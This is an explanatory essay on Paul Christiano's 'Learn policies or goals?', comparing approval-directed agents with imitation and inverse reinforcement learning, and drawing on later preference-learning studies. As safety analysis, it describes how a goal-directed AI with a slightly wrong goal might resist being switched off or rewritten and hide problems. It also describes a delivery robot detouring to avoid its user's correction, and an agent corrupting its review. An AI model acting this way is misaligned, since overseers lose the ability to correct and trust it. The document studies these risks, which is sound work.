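# Paul Christiano's "Learn policies or goals?": should an AI learn what to do, or what people want?

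## The question and the kinds of learner it compares

"Learn policies or goals?" is a short post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Engineers can try to make a machine useful to someone by teaching it directly which actions to take, or by having it work out what the person wants and choose its own actions to achieve that. Christiano had proposed a form of direct teaching, in which an AI learns to make the decisions its human supervisors would most approve of. Many researchers objected that learning goals looked both easier and more powerful. He answered in the post that the two approaches are complements, because an agent that seeks approval can infer goals as one way of earning it.

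The post comes from Christiano's AI control blog, a series of speculative essays on Medium. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported the blog with a grant. In early 2016 copies went up on Arbital, a site for explaining difficult subjects. Their index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 posts and was last edited on 2 February 2016. In the post, Christiano describes his approval proposal of December 2014 as recent, so the post most likely dates from 2015 or the first weeks of 2016. The blog later got its own website. Christiano was writing there, and working on alignment at the AI company OpenAI, by the time of his second interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*.

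### Policies, goals and how machines learn them

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below nineteen degrees and off above that. Researchers represent a goal with a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score. To act on a goal, the agent also needs a world model, which predicts the results of each action, and a planner, which searches the available actions for the one whose predicted results score best.

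A goal, a world model and a planner together determine what the agent does in every situation, so they also make up a policy. The disagreement is therefore about what training should supply. In chess, a designer could try to teach the right move in every position, but there are far too many positions to cover. The designer could instead supply the goal of checkmate and the rules of the game, and leave the rest to search. Researchers who had this picture in mind understandably thought goals were the better thing to learn.

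Imitation learning trains an AI to do what a person would do in its place. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey of learning methods for physicists, describes the usual set-up, in which the system learns a policy from pairs (o, a) without a reward function. Each pair records what an expert observed and the action the expert then took. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats predicting the action from the observation as an ordinary prediction problem. A system that learns this way can end up in situations the expert never demonstrated. One remedy is to let the system act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches.

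Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of evidence to search for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an approach in which the designer writes a reward function with adjustable parameters, and the algorithm looks for the settings that best account for what the expert did. Most such algorithms alternate between two steps, typically working out how an agent with the current reward function would behave, then adjusting the parameters to bring that behaviour closer to the expert's. More than one reward function can fit the same behaviour.

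Once the algorithm has found a reward function, ordinary reinforcement learning can train a new policy on it. The physics survey gives a case where this is attractive. Operators of particle accelerators can recognize a good beam, but they rely on intuitions built up over decades that are hard to write down as a formula.

Some methods don't fit neatly into either family. In generative adversarial imitation learning, one part of the system learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner is rewarded for fooling it. The learner is therefore trained on a learned score, as a goal learner is, but training succeeds when its behaviour can't be distinguished from the expert's, which is the aim of imitation.

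### The approval-directed rule

Christiano's own candidate is a different kind of learner, which he describes in *Approval directed agents* using a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. The overseer is the person, possibly with AI help, whose judgement the AI learns from. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the expected rating Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, Arthur picks the action a that maximizes E[r(a)], where r(a) is the rating Hugh would give a after that long consideration and E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure about.

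Usually Arthur predicts what rating Hugh would give, without asking him. If Hugh had to give every rating himself, the proposal would just be a cumbersome way of giving orders. With prediction, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend longer on a decision than any real supervisor could, and can have assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. He can rate very small decisions too. With a chess program, he might rate each choice about which lines of play to explore, as well as the final move.

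How Arthur would make the prediction depends on the kind of AI available. Christiano's easy case is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. For each action, the programmer asks it what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give that action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest score. A harder case is a system that can only learn from labelled examples. Hugh enters some real ratings, for any moment and any action he likes, and Arthur uses them to improve his predictions, which he still uses to choose actions. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and said he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

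Arthur chooses actions by their *expected* ratings, so his choices depend on how Hugh uses the scale. Suppose Arthur is about to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests two fixes and would probably use both. Hugh can judge the action by what Arthur knew when he took it, so that crossing without knowing the bridge is safe gets a low rating. Or Hugh can make the ratings reflect how bad each result would be. With invented numbers, suppose a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0, stopping unnecessarily gets 0.995, and stopping when the bridge was about to fall gets 1. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but stopping now has one slightly above 0.995,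 so Arthur stops.

Consequences still matter in this scheme, since Christiano says that Hugh should give the higher rating to the action he expects to turn out better. But Arthur acts on his prediction of how Hugh would weigh those consequences, rather than on a goal of his own. Arthur therefore does only what looks good to both of them, and the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able.

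### One email, four assistants

Suppose a user's colleague in another city asks her for an hour on Thursday to go over a budget, and she leaves the reply to her AI assistant. She wants the meeting, but she often mixes up time zones.

If the assistant is an imitation learner, it writes the email she would have written, including her tone and abruptness. If she would have offered three o'clock when she meant two, the assistant makes the same mistake.

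An approval-directed assistant compares possible replies by the rating she would give each one after thinking it over. On reflection she would notice the confusion about the hour, so she would rate the corrected reply higher. But suppose the colleague's office closes early on Thursdays, and she couldn't discover this by reflecting. Then a reply that proposes half past five may score as well as a sensible one, even if the assistant knows about the closing time.

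The other two assistants learn values, meaning they try to work out what she wants and act on it. Narrow value learning aims to learn the subgoals and instrumental values she is pursuing now. From her calendar and earlier messages, a narrow value learner infers that she wants the budget settled this week, so it arranges the meeting. It might send a message she would never have thought of, or put an hour in both calendars without sending a message. Ambitious value learning aims to learn her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough for the system to act on them without her. An ambitious value learner may cancel the meeting because it concludes that her life would go better if she left this job and that the budget is one of the things keeping her there. It could be right, but such preferences are far harder to learn reliably than her wish for a meeting.

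IRL is a method that a designer could use for either the narrow target or the ambitious one, so it does not get an assistant of its own here. The line between those targets is not sharp. In *Act based agents*, a companion post, Christiano considers a machine choosing a chess move. He can have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), about what it leads to (he would rather not lose the bishop), about the game, about whether people will respect his research team if the machine wins, and eventually about living a fulfilling life. He admits that he does not know where in this series the important change happens.

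On an ordinary day, all four assistants might send nearly the same email. Christiano expected approval-directed and goal-directed systems to behave similarly too, noting that he very often decides what a piece of code should do next by asking what he wants the end result to be. The assistants act differently when one of them is wrong about the user or knows something she doesn't.

### Why a slightly wrong goal looked dangerous

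The safety argument begins with mistakes. In a paper on open problems in alignment research, Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote two worries from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One is that a system's objective may not match human values, which are very hard to define. The other is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at whatever task it has.

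A small error in the goal becomes a serious problem in a capable, goal-directed AI. If the assistant that cancels meetings is wrong about what would make the user's life go well, she may notice and try to switch it off or rewrite its goal. Either outcome is bad by the assistant's current goal, since nobody will then pursue that goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent both. Christiano describes systems with misspecified goals as "actively opposed to their users" and motivated to conceal possible problems. He also worried about lock-in, meaning design decisions that nobody can later undo. A goal-directed AI might never correct a wrong goal, a bad decision theory or badly chosen starting beliefs on its own.

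Most proposals of the time responded by trying to get the goal right. Christiano suggested not giving the AI a goal, and *Superintelligence 21*, a page from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, presented his idea as an alternative to loading values into an AI. One attraction was that the overseer has less to judge. An overseer who evaluated a very powerful agent's outcomes would in principle have to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Christiano thought that evaluating actions could begin with simple agents and simple overseers, and that both could be improved together. An approval-directed agent would also have no reason to preserve its own design. If Hugh would approve of a change to Arthur's reasoning, or even to who oversees him, Arthur makes the change.

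Christiano therefore expected approval-direction to "fail gracefully". In his example, the overseer, Hugh, is extremely apathetic and looks at each proposed action only superficially. The resulting agent behaves lackadaisically rather than energetically pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values, and people soon notice, unless Hugh has deliberately approved of actions that hide the problem. Similarly, if Arthur turns out cleverer than Hugh expected, some of his intelligence goes to waste, and Hugh can fix that by trial and error.

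Christiano offered no experiment to support this argument about incentives, and he hedged it with "seems" and "probably". The apathetic overseer is also a fairly easy test. A bored Hugh gives poor guidance, but nothing in the example rewards Arthur for misleading him, and critics would focus on cases where something does.

### Act-based agents and the limit they share

In *Act based agents*, Christiano groups approval-directed agents, imitation learners and narrow value learners as "act-based", a name he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher and one of his regular critics. He defines an imitation learner as one that takes the action the user would *tell* it to take, which differs slightly from the usual definition. He says the three are alike in working from the user's short-term, instrumental preferences. The group does not include ambitious value learning.

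This grouping differs from the division between policies and goals in the earlier post's title. A narrow value learner infers goals, but Christiano classes it as safe, along with the imitators. He was concerned with how far into the future the preferences reach, and whether the user is still around to correct the system when it gets them wrong.

He defends the whole group with an example. A system needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that killing the user is something she would not approve of, would not do herself and does not want. A system that starts with a roughly correct picture of her preferences will also tend to ask her what to do and to avoid manipulating her, which gives her the chance to correct what it still gets wrong. Christiano compares the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a massive crater of behaviours that are good enough, so designers only have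 to land somewhere in the crater. Yudkowsky doubted that the crater is so easy to hit.

Christiano concedes that all three share the drawback that "they only have as much foresight as the user", though he says this is in some sense why they are robust. If the Thursday meeting is a mistake the user cannot foresee, an act-based assistant will still arrange it for her. For such systems to act wisely, the user has to be wise and roughly the AI's intellectual peer.

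In Christiano's picture, an AI takes an action only if people can see how it serves their goals. He thought this demand might be realistic. The user can get help from other AI systems, or leave the judging to people she trusts, as users of software already do. It seemed fine to him if a person needs a few days to understand and evaluate a decision that the AI makes in a few seconds, as long as somebody can understand it eventually.

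## Christiano's answer: an approval-seeking agent can use goal inference

In "Learn policies or goals?" Christiano responds to three objections from researchers who preferred to teach goals. The first is that a policy is often easiest to describe as a goal plus a world model, so the goal should take less data and computation to learn. The second is that evidence about how the world works and what people want is plentiful, while feedback on an AI's individual decisions is hard to get. The third is that decisions chosen for approval are never better than the overseer's judgement, though people would ultimately like machines to decide better than any human. Christiano accepts much of this, but he argues that an approval-seeking agent can get most of the advantages of learning goals by using goal inference itself. His example of goal inference is IRL, but he says the point is more general.

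### Goals can be much shorter than policies

The classic statement that goals are simpler comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to IRL.

A small example shows how large the saving can be. A robot moves around a floor of 100 squares and can go north, south, east or west on each one. A table with a move for every square takes 200 bits, because picking one of four moves takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers. If the user simply wants the robot to reach a certain square, naming that square takes about 7 bits. The robot also has to know how its moves work and how to search for a route, but it can learn these once because they are the same for every target.

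A learner that finds out separately for each square which move the user approves of needs the full 200 bits. But if it considers the hypothesis "she approves of moves towards her target", it again needs only about 7 bits to find the target, plus the bits to state the hypothesis, say 50. For twenty floors with a different target on each, that makes 190 bits in all, against 4,000 for the tables. An IRL learner needs only 140, because its designers have already built in the assumption that people act to get what they want.

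Christiano makes the same point with a thought experiment in which you are the agent and have to earn the approval of an alien overseer. You could watch how the aliens behave, use an IRL algorithm to work out what they value, and then help them get it. If the aliens gave you a good IRL algorithm as a hint, you wouldn't have to invent one. You might start with another strategy or later find a better one, but over the long run you should earn approval at least as well as if you had followed this plan. Christiano claims only that maximizing approval is not "(much) harder" than IRL, which allows for a small difference like the 50 bits.

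The reply works only if the learner can represent the hypothesis linking approval to goals, training leads it to that hypothesis, and it has enough time to get there. A person among aliens would probably think of watching them, but it is much less obvious that a neural network trained on approval ratings would do anything equivalent.

### What happens when engineers try both

Language models offer a fairly direct test because engineers train them both ways. In the two-stage method, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model is trained to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model's policy directly on the comparisons.

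In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why the two-stage method tends to perform better. In theory it shouldn't, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and it may lose some. They proved that, under certain idealized conditions, both methods produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of scores and training finds the best solution each time.

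They then ran the comparison on a practical task, summarizing forum posts, with three sizes of an open language model called Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). They trained one set of policies directly on 92,900 preference pairs. For the other set, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same model with one extra layer to produce a score. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. Both methods used the same training algorithm and settings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the summaries. The policies trained with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used fewer preference pairs.

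Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can therefore learn from fewer examples, and the second stage then only has to consider policies that do well by some simple standard. If this is right, the advantage should vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as doing, so they built two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and the gap shrank to about one point. In the second, the score counted how many words of a summary matched a human-written reference in the right order. A judge would have to know the reference to apply that score, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The gap disappeared on this task. The researchers also tested several rival explanations, such as the number of training examples, and found the least evidence against this one.

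A footnote in the same paper gives an example very similar to the grid. A system can learn a score for getting through a maze just by seeing that, of all paths, people prefer those that reach the goal without crossing a wall. To learn the policy directly, it needs examples that show how people rank the directions in every cell.

So the premise behind the objection has good support, at least for tasks that are easier to judge than to do. But it weakens the case for approval-seeking less than one might expect. The reward model in these experiments predicts which summary people will prefer, so it is already a model of approval if a whole summary counts as one action. An agent that predicts ratings and looks for the action with the highest one works much more like the winning method than the losing one.

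Smaller actions are harder to rate. The rating for a single step in the maze depends on everything that comes after it, which can make the ratings as complicated as the policy. Swamy and colleagues also found this with summaries, where a reward model that built its score from word-by-word choices predicted preferences less accurately than one that scored the whole summary. Christiano wanted overseers to be able to rate very small decisions, and for those the agent does need the hypothesis about goals.

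The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a learner will find this hypothesis unaided. The directly trained policies had essentially the same network and the same data as the reward models, so in principle they could have reached an equally good solution, but they didn't. The researchers saw no obvious way to steer them to it except by training a reward model first. Although a fairly small network making one pass through its training data isn't choosing a strategy as a person among aliens would, the result makes the aliens' hint look more important than Christiano's brief mention suggests.

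Later work has narrowed the conditions under which learning a reward first helps. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the two-stage method with DPO when one of the models is too weak. If the policy network can't express the best policy but the reward model can express the true reward, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO does at least as well. Either can happen in practice, and they mention a system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

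They also found that the methods need different amounts of data, even when both models are strong enough. In a task they constructed, the reward depends on only k out of d features, and the learner sees n comparisons. DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a suitable reward learner's error is roughly (k log d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, these rates are 1,000/n and about 35/n, leaving out constants. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a reward-first training method, warns against generalizing too far from this result because the set-up is deliberately stylized. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also concludes that the better choice depends on the data available, what the models can express and how wrong their assumptions are.

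The comparison looks similar when the learner has demonstrations instead of preferences. On the grid, if the target lies to the north-east, going north and going east are often equally good. A table copied from the user records which of the two she happens to choose, which a learner who knows the target can ignore. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied questions with many correct answers. If a question has ten correct answers, a demonstrator might draw on any of 1,023 selections of them. They showed that when the demonstrator always answers correctly, assuming that the rule for correctness comes from a small known set is strictly weaker than assuming that the demonstrator's policy does. Standard imitation can fail under the weaker assumption, but their method succeeds, and the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with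 the number of candidate rules.

Rewards are not simpler in every task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, advises engineers to ask whether a policy or a reward describes the behaviour they want more economically. For a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet, a learned reward helps it cope with new terrain. For handling objects, it is often hard to work out which features of the scene the reward should depend on, so copying the movement may be easier. Ng and Russell's description of rewards as "transferable" also needs qualifying. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward can in principle carry over to an environment that works differently, where a copied policy would fail, but demonstrations in a single environment don't fully determine the reward.

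### A few ratings and a lot of watching

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano admits that there is much more data showing that X leads to Y than data showing that the user approves of X. On the grid, a yes-or-no rating supplies at most one bit, so a learner with no other evidence would typically need at least 200 ratings to fill in an arbitrary table. If the user walks around the same floor, an observer can see where she goes without asking her for ratings.

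Christiano's reply relies on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with a large amount of unlabelled data. The agent watches people in many situations and infers which outcomes they want. It then needs approval ratings only to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes". It may not even need those ratings, because giving a rating is itself something the overseer does. If she generally acts to bring about what she wants, she presumably rates actions with that aim too. A person could infer this without seeing any ratings, and Christiano thinks a good predictor probably could too.

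The number of ratings a learner needs depends on which other hypotheses it has to rule out. Suppose an email assistant can't tell whether its user approves of emails because they get her meetings arranged or because they are short and polite. Most of the emails she likes will fit both explanations. To separate the two, the assistant needs her rating of a rude email that arranges a meeting, or a polite one that doesn't. A dozen such ratings could be more useful than a thousand routine ones.

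In practice, training has used far more than a few approval judgments. The summarization experiment used 92,900 comparisons for one narrow task, although its models had already learned from a large body of text, which is roughly the unlabelled observation Christiano had in mind. His reply also depends on the kind of training. He says the shortage of approval data would be "a huge problem" for a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and selects them by how they behave.

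In this reply, Christiano has the learner extract "desired outcomes" from people's behaviour, but an approval-directed agent uses its concept of what people want only to predict ratings. If the concept is slightly wrong, some predictions fail and further ratings can correct it. A designer who installed the same concept as the agent's goal would lose this way of correcting it. The reply is therefore consistent with *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, where he assumes that AI systems will eventually use data with superhuman efficiency but recommends against assuming that they will form a concept such as "what Hugh wants" precisely enough for people to use it directly as a goal.

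### Overseers who improve along with the agent

Christiano accepts that an approval-directed agent can't do better than its overseer's judgement, so he tries to improve that judgement. The overseer evaluates each action with the help of another approval-directed agent, so a human and an AI judge the action together. He calls this bootstrapping and says it is central to his optimism about the approach.

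*Approval-directed bootstrapping* explains how this would work. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one slightly smarter again. The designer starts this process by defining an action's rating as the one Hugh, the human overseer, would give if asked. Before answering, Hugh can consult a second copy of Arthur, the agent. He oversees that copy too, and can consult a third while he does so. Nobody has to run this endless chain, because each time Arthur proposes an action there is some chance that Hugh really does rate it, and a model of his judgement is trained on those ratings. Arthur isn't much help at first, but as he improves he gives Hugh better advice, which makes Hugh a more capable overseer.

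The crux is how capable the team has to be. Christiano addresses this in *Abstract approval-direction* with an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think, but doesn't have to find out where the diamond really is.

Suppose the AI's evidence makes box A 70% likely. An overseer who has the same evidence and spends at least as long thinking about it will prefer A, so the AI expects a higher rating for A and picks it. An overseer who has seen only part of the evidence might prefer B, and the AI would then pick B despite what it knows. If the overseer has looked inside the boxes, the AI still picks A, because it doesn't know what he saw and so still expects A to get the higher rating. The overseer therefore needs to know everything the AI knows,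 but doesn't need to know more. This is far easier than judging whether an entire future would be good, but it is still hard when the AI is very capable.

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version that Christiano says programmers could already write. A human operator reviews only a small share of the agent's actions. A second learner can challenge a proposed action, and the operator then scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from as many AI assistants as she needs. This requires that the AI be nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them, that the operator and her assistants can tell good explanations from bad ones, and that the AI cannot learn to corrupt the review. He expected the explanations to be difficult even for ordinary systems, because it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to train it to explain to an operator why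 a particular motor action suits the situation. As far as he knew, nobody had studied bootstrapping.

Some evidence now suggests that a weaker judge can usefully supervise a stronger performer. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method for training models on tasks without checkable answers by comparing pairs of outputs. The trained model's win rate against its own starting version was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion, which fits the idea that the gap between judging and producing widens as models grow. But neither result tests the difficult case for bootstrapping, in which an AI has evidence its judge lacks. The judge of a summary can be given the whole forum post.

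IRL has its own way to exceed human ability. It can model people's decisions as partly rational and partly mistaken, keep the rational part, and pursue it with better planning and better knowledge of the world. Christiano found this intuitively appealing but thought it was unclear whether it could work, because it is hard to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

### Why not simply build an IRL agent?

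Christiano prefers an approval-directed agent, which might do well by running IRL, to a system built directly on IRL, even though starting with IRL would presumably be easier. He prefers it because the agent treats the goal it infers as an approximation, useful for predicting what people will approve of. If the agent predicts that users would object to the consequences of pursuing that goal, it can do something else.

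Another of his posts on Arbital gives the example of a delivery robot. The robot assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting a parcel delivered to her home and 40% to her wanting it at her office. It uses a simple form of IRL that always maximizes its current best guess at her reward function, so it sets off for her home. One route goes past the restaurant where she is having lunch. If she sees the robot going the wrong way, she will tell it.

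Suppose a delivery to the right place scores 1 and a delivery to the wrong place scores 0. By the user's standard, the route past the restaurant scores 1, because she corrects any mistake, and a route that avoids her scores 0.6 on average. But the robot scores its plans by its current reward function, which counts only a delivery to her home. It therefore gives avoiding her a score of 1 and meeting her a score of 0.6, since there is a 40% chance that she will send it to the office. The robot would accept a detour that lowered its score by up to 0.4 to keep out of her sight.

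An approval-directed robot can easily solve this problem, because it can predict that the user would obviously say no if asked whether it should avoid her so that she can't correct it. Designers can also solve it while keeping the robot goal-directed. They can define its goal as whatever the user's preferences turn out to be in light of everything it will ever observe, including her future corrections, which gives it a reason to seek her out. Christiano found this second solution more attractive intuitively, but harder to apply when the robot can't do the full calculation. He didn't think the problem was a serious obstacle to value learning, so the example supports indirection without showing that IRL agents must avoid correction.

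His other reason is that approval-direction makes explicit the standard researchers have in mind when they say that one IRL method is better than another. A method is good if it helps the AI find actions that people approve of highly. The AI can then work on improving the method, as its designers do, and can add other techniques or switch to them if they work better. Christiano thought that IRL needed a lot more work before it would suit very intelligent agents. He wasn't optimistic about finding the right version soon, and wasn't sure one exists, so he wanted to be able to leave part of the problem to a clever AI. An agent that does this may well contain a planner pursuing the inferred goal, which is a separate worry.

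Christiano's claim that the indirect route does no worse than IRL holds most clearly when performance is measured by approval. Measured by the user's real interests, the indirect route could do worse. In the example of the colleague whose office closes early on Thursdays, an IRL assistant that knows the closing time and has correctly inferred that the user wants the meeting will propose an earlier hour, while an approval-directed one may settle for half past five. Bootstrapping is meant to address this problem by having an AI assistant tell the user about the closing time before she judges the email. If it can't keep her that well informed, the indirect route can lead to mistakes that an accurate IRL agent would avoid.

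## Why inferring human goals is hard

An accurate IRL agent would be a strong rival to an approval-directed one, but Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to build it. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, another of his posts on Arbital, he set aside the practical obstacles by supposing that the AI has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thought this problem was still wide open, and very hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who republished the post in a series on value learning, equates the problem with ambitious value learning given unlimited computation and data.

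### Prediction cannot pick out the mistakes

The table already shows what the person will do in any situation. An AI that acts on it will imitate her perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than she does, it needs an error model to determine where to depart from the table. If she takes a wrong turning on the way to the station, a sensible error model would count the turning as a mistake and the station as what she wanted. Another error model could count the turning as deliberate and her later complaints about it as the mistake.

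Two error models can reproduce the whole table yet classify different entries as mistakes, so engineers can't choose between them by checking which predicts better, as they usually would. More observations can't help either, because the table is already complete.

The error models of the time were very simple. Most added random noise to the observations or assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Christiano objected that people aren't rational agents with some noise added. Evolution produced a complicated mess of interacting processes. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue for them. He expected that a model of human imperfections would be no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He also suspected that cognitive science would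 eventually show that the question wasn't well defined.

Christiano accepted that simple models of human error work in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally. He thought they may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Cake on 70% of evenings

Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of noisy choice, can be used to express the problem in numbers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for a choice between two options. The probability that someone picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more she values it than the second, and β measures how consistently she chooses what she values. She is equally likely to pick either option when β = 0, and almost always picks the one she values more when β is very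 high.

Suppose someone eats cake on 70% of evenings. Then βd = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and her behaviour determines only this product. She might like cake mildly (d = 0.85) and choose fairly consistently (β = 1). She might love it (d = 8.5) and choose carelessly (β = 0.1). Or she might dislike it (d = −0.85) and tend to choose what she likes less (β = −1). All three explanations predict cake on 70% of evenings, so watching her for longer wouldn't distinguish them. But an AI that believed either of the first two would serve cake every evening, while one that believed the third would never serve it.

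Researchers normally exclude the third explanation by requiring β to be zero or more. This is a sensible assumption about people, but counting cakes could not confirm it.

The first two explanations can also lead to different decisions when the AI has to make trade-offs. Suppose the same person goes for a walk on 60% of mornings, which gives a product of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If she is equally consistent at both times of day, she values the cake about twice as much as the walk. If her evening choices are four times as consistent as her morning ones, she values the walk nearly twice as much as the cake. The same ambiguity applies to behaviour over many steps. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a noisy chooser's policy in that setting also depends on the reward only through this product.

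The noisy-choice model does worst with mistakes that people make regularly. In an example Shah gave in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, someone prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but when day 30 arrives, she takes the one chocolate. If she does this every time, random error is an unlikely explanation, so the model tends to infer that she wanted the single chocolate all along.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

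In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, where the planner includes all her biases and turns the reward function into a policy, p(R). Like Christiano, they assume that the AI knows her policy perfectly. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal. The proof uses a planner that outputs her actual policy whatever reward function it is given.

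The possible loss can be measured by regret, the gap between the best score achievable under a reward function and the score that the AI's policy gets, and it is large. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether simplicity could pick out the right pair of planner and reward. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces that policy. This sets a minimum length for the program, and three useless pairs come very close to it.

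| Planner | Reward function | What an AI maximizing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her actual policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since all actions score the same |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she would do, 0 otherwise | Copy her |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she would do, 0 otherwise | Anything except what she would do |

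Even if choosing the simplest explanation somehow led to the right pair of planner and reward, simplicity couldn't distinguish that pair from its opposite. If you reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. This adds only a few symbols to the program, so what a person wants and the exact opposite are about equally simple.

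These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always design one in which the right answer is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that a sensible account of someone's goals and biases is much longer than the useless ones, because it would have to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to say how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and a person sometimes changes her mind about it after hearing an argument.

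A blog post about the paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains why this matters more for goals than for physics. No observation could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts, but a physicist could use either theory to make predictions. Two accounts of a person's goals can also predict identical behaviour, yet an AI that maximized one could act very differently from an AI that maximized the other.

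Christiano's approval-directed agent uses its account of what people want only to predict how the overseer will rate each action. If two accounts predict the same rating for every action, the agent will do the same thing whichever it believes. It doesn't have to decide which of the overseer's judgements are mistaken, but it will act on the mistaken ones too.

### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair". They proposed adding what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't be derived from observation alone. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

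One such assumption is that people are close to optimal. Shah and his co-authors tested it in a 2019 paper that used simulated people in small grid worlds. When they trained a planner and a reward function together only to match behaviour, the learned rewards were useless, and an agent that maximized them scored about zero on average. They had more success when they first trained the planner to act optimally and then let it adjust to the observed behaviour. They also tried supplying the true rewards for some of the tasks, so that the system could learn the simulated people's biases from those tasks and use them to infer the rewards for the rest.

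In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) took the second approach further by training a network on behaviour paired with known goals. The network learned to infer goals directly from behaviour, without a separate error model. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it could do this even from extremely poor demonstrations, as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. But the people it later observes must behave like those in the training data, and someone has to supply the true goals for training. An experimenter can do that when the task is to reach a marked spot, but nobody has labelled examples of what people really want from a city.

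Horter and colleagues supplied some of the missing judgement by using a language model to estimate whether each human preference reflected a cognitive bias. Training then gave less weight to the preferences judged likely to be biased. Even when three-quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer, the resulting model chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained in the usual way. However, the test questions had accepted right answers, and the researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the detector where its judgements were systematically backwards. This was a small version of the mirror-image problem, and they solved it with outside information about what was correct.

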